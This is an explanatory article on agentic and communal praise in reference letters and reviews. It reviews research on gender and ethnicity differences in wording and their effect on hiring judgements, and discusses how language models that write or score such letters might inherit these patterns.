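# Agentic and Communal Praise in Assessments Written or Scored by Language Models

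## What agentic and communal praise are

Agentic praise is praise for leading, achieving, deciding and acting independently, while communal praise is for warmth, helpfulness, cooperation and care for others. Both appear in reference letters, performance reviews and other assessments of people. Since about 2003, researchers have asked whether women and men receive different proportions of each, and whether the difference makes anyone less likely to be hired. People now also use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft these texts and score candidates. Since 2023, researchers have been asking the same questions about the models.

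Here are two invented letters about one student:

> Anna Berg finished in the top five of eighty students in my statistics course. On the group project she took charge of four classmates, chose the design, and drove the work to a result we have since submitted for publication. She is confident and works independently. I recommend her without reservation.

> Anna Berg finished in the top five of eighty students in my statistics course. On the group project she brought four classmates together, listened to each of them, and helped them reach a result that we have since submitted for publication. She is generous and a pleasure to work with. I recommend her without reservation.

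Both letters contain the same rank, project and recommendation, and neither contains any criticism. Most people would probably guess that a committee hiring someone to run a research group would prefer the letter in which Anna takes charge. For a job on a children's ward, they might well guess the other letter. Either way, the committee would be reacting to the register of praise, which is the kind of words the writer uses to approve of Anna, as distinct from how strongly the writer approves.

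Real referees differ like this too. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation for computer science* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023), a study of nearly 4,000 letters for master's programmes at Fordham University, quotes two about the same woman. A male referee called her "diligent, well behaved and courteous", while a female referee called her "very bold" and wrote that she never hesitated to voice her opinion. Zhao and colleagues think the referees' genders may explain the contrast. One pair of letters can't settle that, since the referees may have known her in different settings.

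### Agency and communion

The terms come from the psychologist David Bakan, who applied them to much more than praise in *The Duality of Human Existence* (1966). He used "agency" for an organism's existence as a separate individual, including its self-assertion and urge to master things. He used "communion" for the organism's participation in a larger whole, including contact, openness and cooperation. The word "agency" was not in itself a compliment, because Bakan also connected agency with isolation and alienation.

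Psychologists treat agency and communion as two basic dimensions along which people perceive themselves and others. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) defines agentic content as qualities that matter for reaching goals, such as being ambitious or capable, and communal content as qualities that matter for forming and keeping relationships, such as being friendly or fair. A common shorthand for the two is "getting ahead" and "getting along".

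The evidence suggests that agency and communion are separate dimensions, so a better leader need not be a less kind person. Abele and colleagues had 1,808 people in six countries rate themselves on 28 traits, then ran a factor analysis, a method that finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. This produced two groups, one agentic and one communal, and no trait belonged substantially to both. Leadership ability, for example, had a loading (roughly, a correlation) of 0.58 with the agentic factor and 0.02 with the communal one. People's overall scores for agency and communion correlated at 0.33, on a scale where −1 would mean perfect opposites and 0 no relation, with a range from 0.22 in Germany to 0.54 in China. So a person can be high on both, and someone high on one is a little more likely to be high on the other. Some of that correlation may come from people rating themselves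 generously on every trait, but a strong trade-off between agency and communion would be hard to reconcile with these results.

Agentic and communal wording can crowd each other out in a letter because space is limited, even though a person can have both kinds of traits. In 2003 Trix and Psenka analyzed 312 letters for people who had won faculty posts at a large American medical school, and the letters averaged 246 words. In a letter that short, a sentence about kindness leaves less room for results. This matters when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) puts both kinds of wording on a single scale.

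Abele and colleagues divide agency into assertiveness and competence, and communion into warmth and morality. Gender stereotypes apply to some of these parts more than others. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019) had 628 Americans describe men, women or themselves. Both male and female raters judged men and women equal in instrumental competence (effectiveness in getting work done) but judged women less assertive. If one letter called a woman productive and another called a man forceful, both would contain agentic praise, but the pair would still follow the stereotype.

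### Two accounts of the link with gender

According to social role theory, developed by the psychologist Alice Eagly, people form gender stereotypes from what they see women and men doing, so someone who mostly sees women looking after children will come to think of warmth as typical of women. *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men Into Social Roles* (Eagly and Steffen, 1984) tested the idea with short descriptions of a woman or a man. When the description gave no occupation, readers rated the woman as more communal and the man as more agentic. When it gave one, they saw homemakers of either sex as communal and employees of either sex as agentic. They even rated employed women as more agentic than employed men, apparently because they assumed that the women had chosen to work. Two other experiments did not support a rival explanation, that the stereotype reflects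 women's lower status at work. For praise, the theory predicts more communal words about women and more agentic words about men, which *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) tested on real letters. The theory also implies that the difference should shrink when the writer knows what work the person does, as a referee usually does.

Madeline Heilman's "lack of fit" account, proposed in 1983, holds that bias against women depends on the job. According to Heilman, Caleo and Manzi (2023), in *Women at Work*, an evaluator compares the stereotype of women with what a job seems to need. If the job seems masculine, as much of engineering and senior management does, the two do not match, and the evaluator expects a woman to do it badly. That expectation then affects what the evaluator notices and remembers, and how they interpret the evidence. The bias should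 fade when the job does not seem masculine. Vague criteria make bias easier, because an evaluator can shift the importance of each criterion to suit a conclusion. In some of the experiments that Heilman and colleagues review, people based their decisions about women, but not about men, on whichever quality they had rated as relatively weak. The account implies that communal praise will help little when a job seems masculine, and that agentic praise may earn a woman less credit than a man. A more forceful letter also carries a risk for a woman, because evaluators penalise women who break the norm of being communal.

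Social role theory is thus mainly about which words a writer chooses, while lack of fit is mainly about how a reader uses them. Neither theory requires the stereotype to stay the same, and it has changed. Heilman and colleagues cite American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018 in which people came to see women as increasingly communal compared with men. The gap in perceived competence disappeared, while the gap in perceived agency hardly changed. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) quotes Eagly's explanation for the communal part: "we have twice the evidence now", because people see women in communal roles at work as well as at home. *Behind Closed Doors*, a 2026 article, argues, however, that a stereotype of women as uncommunal exists alongside the warm one, and that theories of gender at work have neglected it.

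### What else a favourable letter contains

Register is easy to confuse with other features of praise. The examples here are invented.

| Category | What the words do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic wording | Credit leading, achieving, deciding, acting independently | "She set the direction of the project." |
| Communal wording | Credit warmth, help, cooperation, care | "She made time for every newcomer to the lab." |
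| Standout words | Raise the praise to a superlative | "She is an outstanding chemist." |
| Grindstone words | Credit effort and reliability | "She is diligent and thorough." |
| Doubt raiser | Hedge, praise faintly or hint at a problem | "She should do well with some guidance." |
| Plain positivity | Approve without giving a reason | "I think very highly of her." |

The standout and grindstone lists go back to Trix and Psenka. Their standout adjectives include "superb" and "unparalleled", and their grindstone adjectives include "conscientious" and "meticulous". Readers may take praise of effort as a sign that talent was missing, and Trix and Psenka point to a habit of crediting women with effort and men with ability. Context can prevent that reading. One referee in their collection called a woman "a superb experimentalist" and then praised her for being thorough and careful, so the care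 reads as part of the talent.

*Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and colleagues, 2018) describes four kinds of doubt raisers. Negativity openly states a weakness, such as a lack of teaching experience. A hedge, such as "might not be the best", admits uncertainty. Faint praise is a backhanded compliment; Trix and Psenka found a referee who commended a doctor for being "void of mood swings and temper tantrums". An irrelevancy, such as a mention that the candidate is active in church, makes the reader wonder why the writer had nothing better to offer.

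A single letter can contain most of these. The letter about the "superb experimentalist" also describes her as diligent, increasingly independent, a good team player and caring towards others. So it makes more sense to ask how much of each kind of wording a letter contains than to classify letters as agentic or communal.

Even a single sentence can be hard to classify. "She led her team with patience" fits both definitions, because leading is agentic and patience is communal. Someone who must give it one label will probably go by the main verb and call it agentic. The same rule makes "He helped the group win" communal, though a reader could fairly object that the sentence gives him part of the credit for an achievement. Two careful people could label these sentences differently without either being wrong.

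Single words can be hard to classify. "Reliable" belongs to the moral side of communion in the questionnaire items that Abele and colleagues used, but Heilman and colleagues list it under competence, which is part of agency. It is also close to "dependable", one of the grindstone adjectives. Some words have two unrelated senses. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "kind", which can mean "caring" or "type", so a program that only matches strings of letters would count "a new kind of experiment" as warmth. Trix and Psenka quote a referee who wrote, "As an independent worker she requires only a minimum amount of supervision." A word list would score "independent" as agentic, but Trix and Psenka classed the sentence as a doubt raiser because it implies that she needs some supervision.

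### Language models as writers and as judges

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers inside the model, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. In post-training, developers adjust the numbers further so that the model follows instructions and gives answers that raters prefer. The prompt is the text a user supplies to the trained model, such as a list of facts about Anna Berg and a request for a reference letter.

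A model can have two roles in assessing people, and different things can go wrong in each. It can write the assessment, as when a manager enters a few notes about an employee and gets back a finished review. It can also score a person, as when a recruiter enters a CV or a letter and asks for a mark out of ten.

A name-swap test keeps the facts fixed and changes only the name, the pronouns or the stated group. For example, someone gives a model the facts about Anna and asks for a letter, then repeats the request with the name changed to Anton. If Anton's letters tend to describe him as taking charge and Anna's tend to describe her as helping, there is a difference in wording. Establishing this takes many letters, because models usually pick words partly at random and even two letters about Anna would differ. Someone could also put Anna's name on one copy of a finished letter and Anton's on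 another, then ask a model to score both. If the scores differ consistently, there is a difference in weight, meaning that the same words count for more or less depending on whom they describe. Human referees and hiring committees can also produce both differences.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows why the two need separate tests. Suppose a letter has six sentences of praise, and an evaluator gives 2 points for each agentic sentence and 1 for each communal one. Anton's letter has four agentic sentences and two communal ones, so he gets 10 points. Anna's has two agentic and four communal, so she gets 8. The evaluator applies the same rule to both candidates, so a name-swap test on the scoring would show no difference, even though Anna is behind because of how someone described her. Now suppose both candidates have identical letters with three sentences of each kind, but the evaluator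 gives Anna only 1.5 points for each agentic sentence. Anton gets 9 points and Anna 7.5. The letters already match, so comparing them would show no difference, and rewriting Anna's would not close the gap. If the evaluator applies these unequal weights to the original letters, Anton gets 10 points and Anna 7.

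## Whether people describe women and men in different words

Social role theory predicts that people use more communal words about women and more agentic words about men. Researchers have tested this by counting words in real letters, usually from the files of one department or hospital. Some early studies found the predicted pattern, but most of the later and larger ones did not. Even the early differences are small. In the most careful of those studies, the gap was about half a word in a 500-word letter.

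### Letters from the 1990s and early 2000s

The letters Trix and Psenka studied date from the mid-1990s. Grindstone adjectives appeared in 34 per cent of the letters for women and 23 per cent of those for men. Slightly more of the women's letters contained at least one standout adjective (63 per cent against 58), but the men's letters averaged more of them (2.0 against 1.5). The men's letters were also longer and mentioned research more, while the women's contained twice as many doubt raisers.

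These results are weaker evidence of bias than their reputation suggests, though articles such as *Why so Few, Still?*, on women faculty of colour, still cite them. Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations*, point out that every letter supported someone who got the job, so nobody can compare them with letters for people who didn't. Madera and colleagues criticize many early researchers for reporting percentages without testing whether chance could explain them, and for not adjusting for applicants' achievements.

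In 2007 Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki published a study of 886 recommendation letters for 277 applicants for chemistry and biochemistry posts at one American research university. The letters for women and men were more similar than different. They averaged 604 words for women and 555 for men, a gap small enough to be chance, and did not differ in positive or negative language or in words about research and teaching. The letters for men did contain more standout adjectives. However, only 42 of the applicants were women, so a few unusual letters could have shifted the averages. Later writers disagree about the study's result for grindstone words, with Zhao and colleagues reporting fewer in the men's letters and Bernstein and colleagues reporting no difference. The confusion may come from a separate finding that letters with more standout words tended to have fewer grindstone words.

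In the first of two studies, Madera and colleagues counted agentic and communal words in 624 recommendation letters for 194 people who applied for eight junior posts in a psychology department in the southern United States between 1998 and 2006. They could identify 89 of the applicants as women and 103 as men. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) calculated the percentage of each letter's words that appeared on each of four lists.

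| List | Examples | Average share of words | β for applicant's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal adjectives | kind, helpful, warm | 0.69% | −0.16 |
| Social-communal words | colleagues, children, him, her | 8.22% | −0.12 |
| Agentic adjectives | confident, ambitious, independent | 0.81% | 0.16 |
| Agentic orientation | earn, know, think, do | 7.42% | 0.04 |

A negative β means that the words were more common in letters for women, and a positive β that they were more common in letters for men. The first three results were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but the 0.04 was not. So the prediction held for both lists of adjectives and for mentions of other people, but not for the broader agentic list.

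Madera and colleagues' analysis improved on earlier ones. Letters about the same person tend to resemble each other, so they used a multilevel model, a form of regression that allows for this. They adjusted for the referee's gender and for seven facts about the applicant: years in graduate school, publications, first-author publications, honours, postdoctoral years, courses taught and the post applied for. Referees would therefore still choose slightly different adjectives for a woman and a man with the same number of papers and prizes.

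For each kind of adjective, the gap between women and men is about half a word in a 500-word letter. A letter of that length has on average about three and a half communal adjectives (0.69 per cent of its words) and four agentic ones (0.81 per cent). Those averages cover all the letters, so the gap has to be calculated from β. A β of 0.16 means that the wording changes by 0.16 standard deviations when gender changes by one standard deviation. Because the groups are nearly equal in size, going from "woman" to "man" is a change of about two standard deviations, so the gap is roughly 0.32 standard deviations of wording. One standard deviation of either adjective count is about 0.3 per cent of a letter's words, which makes the gap about 0.1 per cent. If one picked a man and a woman at random from these applicants, the man would be described with more agentic adjectives about 59 times in 100,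 compared with 50 if there were no difference.

The agentic result also depends on the adjustments. Before them, the correlation between gender and agentic adjectives was 0.11, which was not significant. Men in this sample had more postdoctoral years, and people with more postdoctoral years got fewer agentic adjectives, so adjusting for those years would have widened the gap. The adjustment is legitimate, but because the agentic result appears only after it, that result deserves more caution than the communal gap, which was there before.

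Madera and colleagues also found that male referees used more of the broad agentic words about women than female referees. They had not predicted this. Men may emphasise agency in general, or women may play it down when writing about other women.

They accept that the effect is small but argue, citing a computer simulation, that small disadvantages can add up over a career. That can happen, but only if the disadvantages mostly go in the same direction from one job and one set of referees to the next, and later letters make that doubtful.

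### Letters that do not fit the pattern

Bernstein and colleagues collected 2,206 letters written between 2011 and 2017. There were 1,161 for posts in experimental particle physics at Fermilab, an American national laboratory, where 39 of the 245 candidates were women. The other 1,045 were for posts in developmental psychology and sociology at Cornell University, where 222 of the 385 candidates were women. The researchers expected more bias in physics. They ran the letters through LIWC with eight word lists, including the agentic, communal, standout and grindstone lists from the earlier studies.

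In both fields, neither male nor female referees described men as more agentic or more outstanding, or women as more communal. Male physicists used more grindstone words about women than about men, by about one word per 1,000-word letter, but they also used fewer negative words about women. Female physicists used more positive words about women than about men. With so many comparisons, a few differences will appear by chance, and none of these three would have remained statistically significant after a correction for that.

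The finding of no difference is more convincing about the social scientists than about the physicists. The physics sample included only 39 women, so it could easily have missed a gap as small as the one in the psychology letters of 1998 to 2006. The Cornell sample would probably have revealed a gap that small, and most of its letters were also for psychologists.

Bernstein and colleagues then searched the letters for words that differed by gender, without using a preset list. In the best-known result, "brilliant" appeared in 16 of the 198 physics letters for women (8 per cent) and 28 of the 963 for men (3 per cent), the reverse of the stereotype. But nine of the eleven terms of praise that differed by gender in physics were more common for men, including "talented", "creative", "innovative" and "intellectual". In social science, twelve of sixteen were more common for women, including words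 for leadership, initiative and ambition, which are agentic by any definition. Bernstein and colleagues note that any one of these words could be a false positive. The overall tilt in each field is harder to dismiss, since chance would produce one that strong less than 3 per cent of the time.

They also noticed that the choice of referee can look like bias. Female social scientists used more communal words than their male colleagues did, equally about women and men, and they wrote 51 per cent of the letters for women but only 32 per cent of those for men. Pooled letters might therefore contain more communal words about women even if every referee treated both sexes alike. This effect is probably small. Female referees' extra communal words came to 0.09 per cent of the text, so the difference of 19 percentage points in who wrote the letters would add about a sixth of a communal word per 1,000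 words to the letters for women. Madera and colleagues had in any case adjusted for the referee's gender.

Zhao and colleagues' results bear on whether letters for women are weaker, not on whether they use different words, because the study did not count agentic or communal words. Research assistants rated the 3,868 letters for positivity and specificity. Letters for women were 11 per cent more positive, 7 per cent more specific and 4 per cent longer than letters for men. The difference in positivity was larger when the referee was a woman (16 per cent) than a man (10 per cent). Among applicants from India, however, letters for men were longer (2,928 characters against 2,419) and more specific. An average over all countries can therefore hide opposite differences, and findings from one country may not apply to another.

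In *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026) examined the newest letters, 431 written by neurologists for American medical graduates who applied to a hospital training programme in New York in 2021–22. They expected the familiar differences but found no significant ones by gender or race in the main analysis. Because they made 16 comparisons, they set a strict threshold for significance and could have missed a small gap. But the figures don't lean consistently in one direction. Assistant professors used slightly more agentic words about women (1.05 per cent of words against 0.88), while full professors used slightly more agentic words (0.98 against 0.91) and slightly more communal words about men. The one significant result was that full professors used more openly gendered words about men, such as "gentleman", though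 these do little to make a man sound more capable.

Kahn, Ceci and Williams (2023), in *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, reviewed research from 2000 to 2020. The review was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by researchers who start out disagreeing. They concluded that women and men on the tenure track were at parity in recommendation letters, as in grant funding and journal acceptances. Women had an advantage in hiring but faced bias in teaching ratings and salary. The Association for Women in Science (AWIS, 2023) warned readers not to take parity in some areas to mean that academic science is free of gender bias. This warning is compatible with the review, because Kahn, Ceci and Williams found bias in two areas and accepted that wider social conditions may hold women back. Ceci and Williams also worked on the physics and social science study, so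 their review should not count as a wholly separate opinion.

### Economists' letters and first jobs

The largest of these collections shows a small difference by gender and a much larger one by ethnicity. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024, revised November 2025) analyzes 6,362 letters for 2,227 new economists who applied to one American research institution between 2017 and 2020. About 80 per cent of the candidates came from American doctoral programmes, 30 per cent were women and 37 per cent identified as Asian. The average letter had 1,154 words, including about 13 standout words and 2.4 grindstone words.

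Hirtle and Kovner measured the letters' length and their use of standout and grindstone words, but not agentic or communal wording. They also recorded whether the referee recommended the candidate to the very best departments, which about 12 per cent of letters did. Such a recommendation is probably more informative to a hiring committee than any adjective. They adjusted for the candidate's field and doctoral programme, and in some analyses for the referee's gender, ethnicity and seniority.

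Letters for women were as long as letters for men and had the same share of standout words, but their share of grindstone words was about 7 per cent higher. A typical letter has 2.4 grindstone words, so the difference amounts to one extra word in every five or six letters. Of the letters for men, 13 per cent contained a top recommendation, and letters for women were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to contain one. This gap shrank and was no longer significant when Hirtle and Kovner adjusted for the referee. Female referees gave fewer top recommendations to both women and men, and they wrote 22 per cent of the letters for women but 15 per cent of those for men. When the researchers compared only letters by the same referee, they found no significant difference between women and men on any measure.

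The results for Asian candidates were different. Their letters were about 100 words shorter and had about two fewer standout words, half because of the shorter length and half because such words made up a smaller share of the text. Grindstone words made up a slightly higher share. The letters were also 4.5 to 6 percentage points less likely to contain a top recommendation, which is 30 to 40 per cent below the rate of nearly 15 per cent for white candidates. When letters by the same referee were compared, Asian candidates' letters were still shorter, with fewer standout words and top recommendations, but the difference in grindstone words disappeared. Having an Asian referee did not close the gap. Letters for Black and Hispanic candidates, whom Hirtle and Kovner combined because only about 1 per cent of the sample was Black, also had fewer standout words but no fewer top recommendations.

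Hirtle and Kovner also examined whether the letters affected careers. About 6 per cent of the candidates got a first job in a top-20 department. Candidates with a top recommendation were 17 percentage points more likely to get one, after adjustment for their programme, field and other characteristics. Because good candidates get both good letters and good jobs, Hirtle and Kovner tried to separate the effect of the letter from that of the candidate, using the fact that some professors praise everyone more than others do. If the students of generous referees get better jobs than similar students of less generous ones, the praise itself has probably helped. The estimate hardly changed, and they conclude that letters have a causal effect.

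That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because more than half of the referees had only one letter in the collection, and many of the others must have had only a few. A professor with two excellent students would look generous even if both letters were accurate.

Weaker letters did not always mean a worse job. After adjustment for their letters, women were 3 percentage points more likely than men to start in a top-20 department, so something else about their applications or the market helped them. Asian candidates were about 5 points less likely to do so, beyond any disadvantage from their letters.

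### Why the studies disagree

The explanations that come up repeatedly are the field, the decade, the word lists, and real differences between the applicants. The table shows the results by field and date.

| Study | Date of letters | Field | Letters | Difference by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trix and Psenka | Mid-1990s | Medicine | 312 | More grindstone words and doubt raisers for women |
| Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki | Published 2007 | Chemistry | 886 | More standout words for men |
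| Madera and colleagues | 1998–2006 | Psychology | 624 | More communal adjectives for women, more agentic ones for men |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 2011–2017 | Physics, social science | 2,206 | None in agentic, communal or standout words |
| Hirtle and Kovner | 2017–2020 | Economics | 6,362 | Slightly more grindstone words for women |
| Rana and colleagues | 2021–2022 | Neurology | 431 | None in the main analysis |

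Gender differences in agentic and communal words are not larger in particle physics, where women are rarest, than in psychology, as they should be if referees relied on stereotypes most where women are rare. Psychologists' letters showed a difference in these words in one study and none in another, and physicists' letters showed none. The physicists' letters did differ by gender on three other word lists, but two of those differences favoured women. Results also vary within medicine. Among the studies that Zhao and colleagues review, letters for surgical trainees had more agentic words about men and more communal words about women, while letters for radiology trainees had more agentic words about women. Bernstein and colleagues cite letters for emergency medicine in which women got more communal words and also more words about ability.

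Field does affect how referees write. Physicists used grindstone words about twice as often as social scientists, for both sexes. In a field where an experiment can involve thousands of people, "hard-working" may be a real compliment. Among candidates in economics, the gap in grindstone words between macroeconomists and most others was nearly four times the gap between women and men. Before Hirtle and Kovner adjusted for field and doctoral programme, the gender gap looked about 50% larger. A researcher who pools specialties can therefore mistake a difference between specialties for one between women and men.

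The results divide more clearly by date. The clearest differences come from letters written before 2007, while later letters show small differences or none. Bernstein and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kobayashi and colleagues that found only minor differences in 2,834 letters for orthopaedic surgery, and those favoured women. Rana and colleagues suggest that neurologists have become more careful about biased language, and that having more women in the profession has helped.

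If the change is real, a weaker stereotype is unlikely to be the cause. In the opinion polls that Heilman and colleagues cite, Americans increasingly saw women as more communal than men. It seems more likely that referees have changed their minds about what belongs in a letter. The studies also differ in other ways, such as the institution and the kind of post, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of date. A good test would score thirty years of letters from one department with the same list, which none of these researchers did.

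Different word lists cannot be the main reason the studies disagree, because Bernstein and colleagues took their agentic and communal lists from the earlier research and still found no difference. But the choice of list can change the result within a single set of letters. Madera and colleagues found a gap with their agentic adjectives and none with their broader agentic list. Hirtle and Kovner warn that their results are sensitive to the choice of words. For example, they removed "work" from the grindstone list because economists use it constantly when describing research. A long list can also hide differences that cancel out. In physics, "brilliant" was more common for women and "talented" for men, so a count that combines them may show no difference.

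**Real differences between applicants.** Referees may describe women as helpful more often because the women they write about did more to help. Madera and colleagues adjusted for publications and prizes, but they had no comparable record of kindness or of hours spent with students, and they say they can't rule out real differences. Zhao and colleagues found that letters for women in Fordham's data science programme were more positive, but the women had also earned higher grades than the men, so the letters may partly reflect better students.

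A letter can look communal when it is only describing a research project. The social-communal list includes "children", and Madera and colleagues report that letters for women contained more words such as "child" and "mother". Bernstein and colleagues found "children" and "family" two to three times as often in social science letters for women, because more of the women studied children and families. Research topics may account for some of the gap on the social-communal list, but they do not account for "kind" and "warm".

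Applicants may also influence the wording, since referees often write with a CV or personal statement in front of them. The evidence on whether men and women describe themselves differently is mixed. *Linguistic analysis of pediatric residency personal statements* (Babal, Gower and colleagues, 2019) compared statements by 85 men and 85 women who had interviewed for training in paediatrics. The men and women used communal words equally often. The only difference was that men used slightly more words about reward, such as "opportunity" (1.80 per cent of their words, against 1.55 per cent of women's). But Babal and colleagues cite earlier studies of internal medicine and general surgery in which women wrote more about relationships and teamwork, and men more about excellence and their own achievements. They think that paediatrics, where most doctors are women, encourages men to write communally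 too. If so, referees in some specialties may be repeating a difference that began with the applicants.

Of the four explanations, the decade fits best, and real differences are the hardest to rule out. But much of the disagreement may need no special explanation, because when the gap is about half a word per letter, the choice of department, adjustments and word list can easily make it appear or vanish. The evidence does not support a general rule that referees describe women as communal and men as agentic, though it is consistent with a small difference of that kind in some places and periods.

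### What a model could inherit

If a model were trained only on letters like these and reproduced their patterns exactly, its letters for Anna and Anton would differ by at most half an agentic adjective and half a communal one per 500 words, and perhaps not at all. The two invented letters about Anna at the start differ far more. If the model's letters varied as much as those of human referees, a tester would need about 150 letters for each name to have a good chance of detecting the gap between Anna's and Anton's.

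The model could also learn differences that depend on the field. It might call a woman in physics "brilliant" more often and "creative" less often, and give a woman in social science more praise for leadership. It could learn from economists' letters to write shorter, less enthusiastic letters for candidates with Asian names. That difference would be larger than any gender difference in the economists' letters, and a test that swapped only "Anna" and "Anton" would not detect it.

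Language models were probably trained on few real reference letters, because the letters are confidential. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Bernstein and colleagues could release theirs. The human figures are therefore more useful as a baseline than as a description of the models' training data. If the gap is several words in a model's letters but half a word in referees' letters, the excess must come from other text or from a later stage of training.

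Even an accurate pattern can lead a model into error. Suppose the women in its training letters really had done more mentoring than the men. A referee who mentions mentoring is reporting what one person did. But a model given only a few notes about Anna, none of them on mentoring, may add a sentence about it because letters for women often contain one. The sentence would fit the average woman in the training letters, but nothing in the notes would show that it was true of Anna.

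## Whether the wording changes how a person is judged

A gap of half a word per letter matters only if readers respond to it. Researchers have studied this by giving letters to professors and recruiters under controlled conditions, and by comparing the words in performance reviews with employees' ratings. Some wording clearly changes judgements. The evidence is strongest for open criticism and praise of ability, and weaker for communal words, where results vary between workplaces.

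### Letters with the gender removed

After counting the words in their 624 letters, Madera and colleagues removed the names of people and universities, replaced the pronouns with "he/she" and "him/her", and asked six psychology professors to read the letters. Each professor read 100 letters, plus 25 that all six read, and imagined hiring for a junior post in a psychology department. The professors rated each applicant from 1 to 9 on four questions, such as how willing they would be to hire the person. They agreed almost perfectly on the shared letters.

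The researchers combined their two communal lists into one score and their two agentic lists into another. After adjustment for publications and other achievements, an applicant whose letter was one standard deviation more communal got a rating about 0.28 standard deviations lower (β = −0.28), or 0.4 points on the nine-point scale. Agentic wording made no significant difference (β = 0.09). Madera and colleagues suggest that professors may expect agency from anyone who applies for such a post, or may look for mentions of publications instead.

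Since the professors did not know which letters were about women, they presumably lowered their ratings for communal words equally for both sexes. Women would then be rated lower only because their letters contained more of those words. The size of that effect is the product of two links, which the researchers estimated in a path model, a set of connected regressions. The link from gender to communal wording was −0.28, which means that women's letters were more communal, and it matches the earlier −0.28 only by coincidence. The link from communal wording to the rating was −0.26.

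−0.28 × −0.26 ≈ 0.07

As with the word counts, the gap between women and men is about twice this figure, so the communal wording lowered women's ratings by about 0.15 standard deviations, or a fifth of a point out of nine. The result was significant in a Sobel test, which checks whether the product of two links differs from zero.

Yet the professors did not rate men significantly higher than women overall. The two findings are compatible because the study could easily have missed a real gap of the size it observed. The plain correlation between gender and rating was 0.09 in favour of men, also a little under 0.2 standard deviations. With about 190 applicants, a correlation must reach roughly 0.14 to be significant. The route through wording was easier to detect because each of its two links was much stronger than 0.09. Something else in the letters could also have helped women and offset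 the communal words, but the results can be explained without it.

A more serious problem is that nobody assigned the communal words at random. Letters with more of them tended to be about people with fewer publications (a correlation of −0.28) and more teaching experience (0.19), and applicants with more publications got much higher ratings. Adjusting for the number of publications doesn't account for their quality. A referee with little to say about an applicant's research may write about the applicant's kindness to students instead, and a professor hiring a researcher would notice how little the letter said about research. So some of the 0.15 may reflect a weaker research record.

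### One doubtful sentence

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides which words each reader sees. Madera and colleagues ran one on doubt raisers in 2018, after counting them in real letters. The real letters contained an average of 0.69 doubt raisers when written for women and 0.55 when written for men, and 13 per cent of letters for women had two or more, compared with 7 per cent of letters for men. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for publications, journal quality and other achievements.

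These were the same 624 letters as in the 2009 study, so the two papers are not independent evidence that referees describe women less favourably. If the people who wrote to that one psychology department were unusual, both results would reflect that.

In the experiment, 305 professors from American universities, 43 per cent of them psychologists, each read a one-page letter for a junior research post. The versions differed only in the applicant's gender and one passage about research.

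| Passage about research | Average rating for research competence (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Plain endorsement: "a solid independent researcher" | 3.78 |
| Irrelevancy: the applicant skis and enjoys photography | 3.96 |
| Faint praise: will become "better than average" | 3.52 |
| Hedge: the referee is "uncertain" about the applicant's potential | 3.43 |
| Negativity: the applicant lacks the skills to be the best | 2.89 |

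Open negativity lowered the applicant's rating by almost a whole point, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Madera and colleagues report that the hedge also lowered ratings significantly, but the averages make that doubtful. With the hedge, the average rating was only 0.09 lower than with faint praise, which they found harmless. The 0.35 gap between the hedge and the plain endorsement could easily arise by chance with about 50 readers in each group. None of the passages affected teaching ratings, probably because all the doubts concerned research.

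Madera and colleagues conclude that doubt raisers hurt women and men equally. They found no significant difference in the penalty, but their experiment was too small to show that the penalties were equal. Among the 45 people who read the openly negative version, the negative sentence lowered ratings by 1.25 points for a male applicant and 0.55 for a female applicant, a difference that may be due to chance.

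If these penalties applied to the real letters, women might lose about 0.05 points out of seven on average. Negativity appeared in 14 per cent of women's letters and 10 per cent of men's, and hedges appeared in 20 per cent of women's and 15 per cent of men's. So an extra 4 in every 100 women's letters would lose 0.89 points, and an extra 5 would lose 0.35. This average is tiny, but the few applicants whose letters include the extra sentence lose much more. Readers are also entitled to take a referee's doubts seriously. Any unfairness begins when a referee expresses a doubt about a woman that they would have left out for a man with the same record.

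### Praise for ability and praise for effort

Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, studied referees and recruiters together. They compared "ability" letters, which praise talent and creativity, with "grindstone" letters, which praise hard work. This contrast is close to the one between agentic and communal praise, since ability belongs to the competence side of agency, but a grindstone letter need not contain any warmth.

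They began with 8,624 real letters for 2,881 new economists who applied to a British university between 2017 and 2021. They classified each letter by its last paragraph, where referees usually sum up. An ability letter used ability words more than the median letter did, and a grindstone letter used grindstone words more than the median. After adjusting for candidate and referee characteristics, they found that women were 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to get an ability letter and 2.8 points more likely to get a grindstone letter. Senior referees accounted for most of the difference. The letters Hirtle and Kovner studied from the same job market also had slightly more grindstone words for women.

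The wording of the letters was also associated with where candidates got their first jobs. Among candidates who found academic jobs and whose letters emphasised neither quality, women were about 13 percentage points more likely than men to start at one of the world's top 200 institutions for economics. Among those with grindstone letters, women had no such advantage. But hiring committees see much more than the letters, so other differences between the candidates could explain this.

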